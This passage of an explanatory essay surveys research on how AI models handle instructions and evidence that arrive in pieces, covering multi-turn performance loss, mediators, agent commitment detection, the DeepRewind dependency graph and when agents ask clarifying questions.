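Each additional test raises the chance of a false alarm. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A positive result is more likely to be false when the disease is rare. Suppose a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test always detects it but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Testing 100,000 people finds all 100 who have the disease but also produces 4,995 false alarms, so only about 2% of the positive results are correct. If everyone with a positive result then has a biopsy that seriously injures one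 patient in 100, the biopsies injure about 50 healthy people to find 100 sick ones.

Good's theorem applies only when observations are free, and these tests are not. A doctor who takes a positive result at face value also gives weak evidence too much weight, as the driver in the fog did.

Microsoft's benchmark can't detect this kind of harm. It includes no patients who were healthy or had only a minor complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false positives, and it counts a needless scan only as an added expense. Tests are worth more when every patient has something seriously wrong, so a system tuned on such patients could order far too many tests for people who come to an ordinary clinic with a headache.

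## Requests and evidence that arrive in pieces

People often reveal what they want from a chatbot over several messages, much as models in Safe-Psych received notes one section at a time. Asking a user a question rarely harms anyone, so a chatbot has less reason than a doctor to stop asking early. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) found that models still answer too early and then struggle to recover.

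### One instruction in five messages

The researchers took complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into parts. In one arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, without giving any numbers. Later messages mention his sister, how fast he works, how many snowballs he needs and how fast they melt.

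GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one part of the request per turn. The tested model was not told that more was coming. It could ask questions, discuss or answer, and the conversation ended when it gave a correct answer or the user had nothing left to reveal. A wrong early answer carried no direct penalty because the model could try again.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it, which could lose information. To check, the researchers gave models all the parts in one message, as a bulleted list. Models scored 95% as high as they did with the original instructions, so the rewording did little harm.

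The main experiment covered 15 models and 600 instructions for writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing documents. Ten runs per instruction in each condition produced more than 200,000 conversations. Scores were 39% lower on average when the parts arrived one at a time, with drops of between 34% and 50% for individual models.

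In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to hurt performance. Translation was an exception. Both models did about equally well whether they received a document whole or two sentences at a time, presumably because a new sentence seldom changes the translation of an earlier one.

### Aptitude and unreliability

Laban and colleagues separate what a model can do on a good run from how much its runs differ. For each instruction, they take the 90th and 10th percentiles of its ten scores:

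aptitude = P₉₀

unreliability = P₉₀ − P₁₀

They then average both measures over all the instructions. Suppose a success scores 100 and a failure 0. A model that solves each instruction in six runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. A model that always solves six instructions out of ten and never solves the other four has the same average score of 60, but its aptitude is 60 and its unreliability is 0.

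Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%, leaving a gap of about 50 points between a good run and a bad run on the same instruction. Part of the increase in unreliability follows from the lower average, because a model that almost always succeeds has little room to be unreliable. But aptitude fell only slightly, so the models could often solve a task from its pieces, even though many runs failed.

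Turning down the randomness in the models' word choices did not fix this. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had an unreliability of 3 to 7 points with complete instructions, but about 30 points with split ones. Even at that setting, hosted models do not always give the same output for the same input, and one different word early in a conversation can change everything after it.

### What an early answer does

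For code and arithmetic, the researchers grouped conversations by when the model first attempted a full answer. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted one on the first turn.

| Point in the conversation of the first full answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| First 20% | 30.9 |
| 20–40% | 40.5 |
| 40–60% | 51.7 |
| 60–80% | 60.4 |
| Last 20% | 64.4 |

These figures don't prove that waiting helps. As with the on-time diagnoses in Safe-Psych, the late answers may have come in easier conversations. A correct answer also ends the conversation, so if the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, every correct first answer would count as late, however early it came.

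A test of repetition gives better evidence. In one version, the user repeated all the parts of the request in a final message. In another, the user repeated everything revealed so far with each new message. The scores below are averages over code, databases, arithmetic and software functions.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All parts in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
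| One part per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One part per turn, then all parts again | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| All parts so far, every turn | 61.8 | 65.3 |

In the second and fourth rows, the models receive the same information in a single final message. They scored 14 to 18 points lower when a conversation came before that message, even though they had extra chances to answer. Something in the earlier conversation therefore lowered their scores, much as a blurry first view delayed recognition of a sharper picture.

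The most likely cause is the model's own earlier answers. Even when a model eventually wrote a correct program, it was 27% longer on average than a correct one written from the complete instruction, which suggests that models patch old attempts instead of replacing them. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model consolidate everything they have told it, then paste the result into a new conversation, so that the model sees their evidence without its own earlier interpretation.

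### A dispute about the cause

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that scores fall but blame a misunderstanding between user and model. They consider an early, provisional answer reasonable, because training rewards models for being helpful and often penalizes evasive replies. The problem arises when the user ignores that answer and adds another detail, which the model treats as approval of its assumptions even though the user may have meant it as a correction.

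They also argue that larger models can't solve the problem, because a user's brief messages leave out information that no model can recover. As evidence, they cite a similar relative loss in performance across models of all sizes. They put this loss at about 60%, but in the original results that is roughly the share of performance the models kept. The argument fits the early turns, when facts are missing, but not the last turn, because by then the user has supplied every part of the request.

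Their remedy is a second model, the mediator, which rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant answers. The mediator follows a few rules that another model derived from past failures, such as collecting facts only from the user and ignoring the assistant's replies. Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on the same four tasks as in the repetition test, with the parts in a more logical order.

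| Model | Complete instruction | One part per turn | With the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(The 91.1 figure is the average of GPT-5.2's four task scores, but the paper prints 92.7.) The two newer models lost 43 and 34 points, so neither greater capability nor training to reason at length had removed the problem by then. OpenAI and DeepSeek have both released stronger models since.

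The mediator recovered about 60% of the loss without adding any facts about the task, so the conversation must already have contained much of what the assistant needed. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a memory system that stored facts about the user raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5. The mediator provides a fresh reading of the user's messages without the old answers, so its success fits the original explanation, that models rely too much on their earlier attempts, at least as well as it fits the new one. A better test would have the simulated user explicitly reject each wrong answer. If misplaced approval causes the loss, most of it should then disappear.

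### Signs of settling inside an agent

A research agent also receives its evidence in pieces, one search result at a time. If a monitor could detect that the agent had settled on an interpretation, it could prompt the agent to look further. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) looked for a sign in the model's internal activity that the agent had settled.

They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require combining facts from several documents. At each step, the agent writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and reads the result. At the fourth step, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers from a middle layer of the network, and compared each pair of runs by cosine similarity:

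cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Ten runs make 45 pairs, and a question's score is the average result across those pairs. A high score means that separate runs have reached similar internal states. The measure needs repeated runs, so it can't show a single run settling on an interpretation.

The number of steps the agent took varied less on questions with higher similarity (correlation −0.35). The correlation was stronger for Qwen-2.5-72B (−0.65) and for Llama on another set of questions (−0.83). On HotpotQA, however, the pattern came entirely from the easier half of the questions. The correlation was −0.02 on the hard questions, where a warning would be most useful.

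Similarity also did not indicate whether the agent was right. It was slightly higher on the 21 questions where the agent mostly repeated the same wrong answer (0.932 on average) than on the 62 it usually answered correctly (0.903), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Much of the signal arises because runs that retrieve the same documents have similar inputs, so they tend to have similar internal states and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text predicted the variation in steps better than the hidden states did (−0.63), and once Mehta and Datta controlled for it, the hidden states added almost nothing. A monitor might do as well by comparing search results, without access to the model's internals.

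They also told the agent, after three steps, to commit to a reasoning strategy. This reduced the variation in steps by 28% compared with adding neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no addition, and the first two did not differ significantly. So an agent can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. We also can't tell from the similarity of its runs whether it settled too early, because that depends on what further evidence would have shown.

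### Recording what depends on an assumption

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records what a research agent has accepted and what it has built on each conclusion. The record is a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and draft passages, with links showing which ones support, contradict or depend on others.

Suppose an agent is investigating why a company's sales fell, and concludes early that a competitor's price cut caused the drop. It plans three searches about the competitor and drafts a paragraph. Then it finds a reliable report that the price cut came after sales fell. DeepRewind withdraws the conclusion and marks the searches and the paragraph as out of date, but keeps the sales figures because they have independent support.

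The system also tries to stop risky commitments in advance. GPT-4o predicts how accepting a conclusion would change the graph, and the system calculates

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − T)

where κ measures how far the conclusion would narrow the live hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts it, and γ is the work needed to undo it. T is the estimated chance that later research would expose a mistake. All four run from 0 to 1, and the system blocks the commitment if the risk exceeds 0.35.

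In the sales example, four items depend on the conclusion, so γ is 0.6 under the system's settings. If κ is 0.9 and λ is 0.3, the average of γ, κ and λ is 0.6. With T at 0.5, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may commit. With T at 0.2, the risk is 0.48 and the agent has to keep the question open. The system therefore lets the agent commit to a conclusion that would be hard to undo, provided the agent is likely to discover a mistake.

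The table shows results with GPT-4o as the research agent. A commitment counts as premature if the agent accepts it and later finds strong enough evidence against it. Recall is the share of reference findings that the final report includes. The reference findings come from DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks.

| Version | Premature commitments | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 31.7% | 16.2% |
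| Undoing only | 31.2% | 17.8% |
| Blocking only | 14.5% | 19.0% |
| Blocking and undoing | 13.1% | 19.6% |

The first column understates the benefit of undoing, because a commitment still counts as premature after the system withdraws it. Recall is a better comparison, and blocking also improved recall more than undoing did. Across four models and two benchmarks, the full system raised recall by an average of 3.6 points and took 14% longer. It helped more when the agent started from a bad guess. When Abaskohi and colleagues started the agent on the least plausible of five hypotheses, the system reduced premature commitments from 46.4% to 20.2%.

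The measure counts a wrong conclusion as premature only if the agent finds evidence against it, so it misses the most persistent errors. An agent could even improve its score by searching less. The gain in recall suggests that this didn't happen here, but the researchers did not check whether GPT-4o's predictions about the graph were accurate.

### When a question is worth asking

A research agent can search for missing evidence, but often only the user knows what they want. Dong and colleagues' rule is that the agent asks only if the answer's value to its decision outweighs the user's effort in answering.

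Suppose an assistant must book one of two flights and is 70% sure that the user prefers the morning one. Booking the preferred flight earns 10 points, booking the other earns nothing, and asking the user subtracts 1 point. Booking the morning flight now earns 7 points on average. Asking first earns 9 if the user answers truthfully, so the assistant should ask.

The assistant also has no idea whether the user wants a window or an aisle seat, and the right seat is worth 1 point. Asking would raise the expected value from 0.5 to 1, which is less than the penalty for asking, so the assistant should pick one. An assistant that asked whenever its confidence was below 60% would instead ask about the seat and guess the flight.

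To apply the rule, a language model states its probabilities, generates the possible replies to each question, and estimates its probabilities again after each reply. In a guessing game where an animal was worth 1 point and a medical diagnosis 10, the rule scored 1.36 points more than the best hand-tuned alternative when each question deducted 0.05 points. When each question deducted 0.20 points, the rule averaged −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0.

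If the model's beliefs were sound, the rule should never do worse on average than asking nothing, since it can always choose not to ask. The model therefore probably overrated its questions. One possible reason is that Bayes' rule requires the beliefs it imagines having after each possible answer to average out to its present belief, but nothing enforces this, so a question can seem valuable when it isn't.

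### Finding the right question

The agents in those experiments chose from a prepared set of questions. In Tang and colleagues' planning tasks, agents had to work out for themselves what might be missing. GPT-6.1 Sol did best of the four models, but its first plan was unworkable in 58% of the tasks, compared with 79–98% for the other three. When the researchers supplied every hidden fact at the start, only 5–28% of the models' first plans were unworkable, so the main difficulty was obtaining the facts.

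GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 8.2 questions per task. On 17 larger tasks, it averaged 11.2 but still learned only 37% of the facts that could change the plan. The simulated operator answered only questions about particular objects, such as when vehicle 1 had to return, and refused to answer general questions like "any other constraints?" An ordinary user might well answer that question, so the test may be harder than many real conversations.

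Feedback partly made up for the questions agents failed to ask. After up to two revisions, 42% of GPT-6.1 Sol's plans were still unworkable. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, and its share of unworkable plans fell from 98% to 58%. Agents can recover this way only if someone checks the plan before it is carried out.

*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that use a web browser on somebody's behalf. A language model played 44 people of different ages and backgrounds and rephrased 74 tasks as each person would put them, sometimes leaving out requirements or adding new ones. Average task completion fell from 68.9% with the original wording to 44.1% with the rephrased requests. Nine models asked only 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and 24% of those questions were about a requirement the user had left out.

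More questions would not necessarily have helped. When Li and colleagues required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion rate on the rephrased tasks fell from 43.4% to 42.1%. Among the cases that scored lower than with the original wording, only 17.1% lost points solely because of something the user had never mentioned. In 59.9%, the agent acted on a requirement the user had stated and got it wrong. Another 11.2% weren't really mistakes, because the agent had stopped for a review at the user's request and the automatic checker counted the stop as a failure.

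*From Questions to Decisions* hides facts that can ruin a plan, so good questions matter far more there. In *AM-BENCH*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of missing information. For each of 48 computer tasks, they wrote one complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. Five models ran every version in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's tools and context), for 20,160 runs in total.

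Unclear goals lowered the share of tasks that agents completed by 57.2 percentage points. Unclear constraints lowered completion by only 2.1 points, but they lowered the share of runs that obeyed all the constraints by 73.0 points. So agents given unclear constraints usually finished the task but broke a rule that the instructions had left vague or omitted. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since an agent can obey an unstated rule only by luck, by caution or by asking.

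The agents received no reply when they asked for clarification. To estimate how much replies would have helped, Huang and colleagues took each run in which an agent asked and replaced its result with the same system's average result on the complete version of the task. For example, if agents asked in 30% of runs, and a full answer would raise the success rate in those runs from 10% to 80%, overall success would rise by 0.3 × 70 = 21 percentage points. This method probably overestimates the benefit, because it assumes that one request would bring back all the missing information.

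Even on this assumption, the agents' questions would mostly have helped them finish work they had left incomplete, and would have prevented few broken rules. An agent without a clear goal can tell that it is stuck, but an agent that hasn't been told about a prohibition has no obvious reason to ask about it, so it is safer for users to state any prohibitions at the start. How often agents asked varied more between harnesses than between models, so developers may be able to change it without retraining the model.
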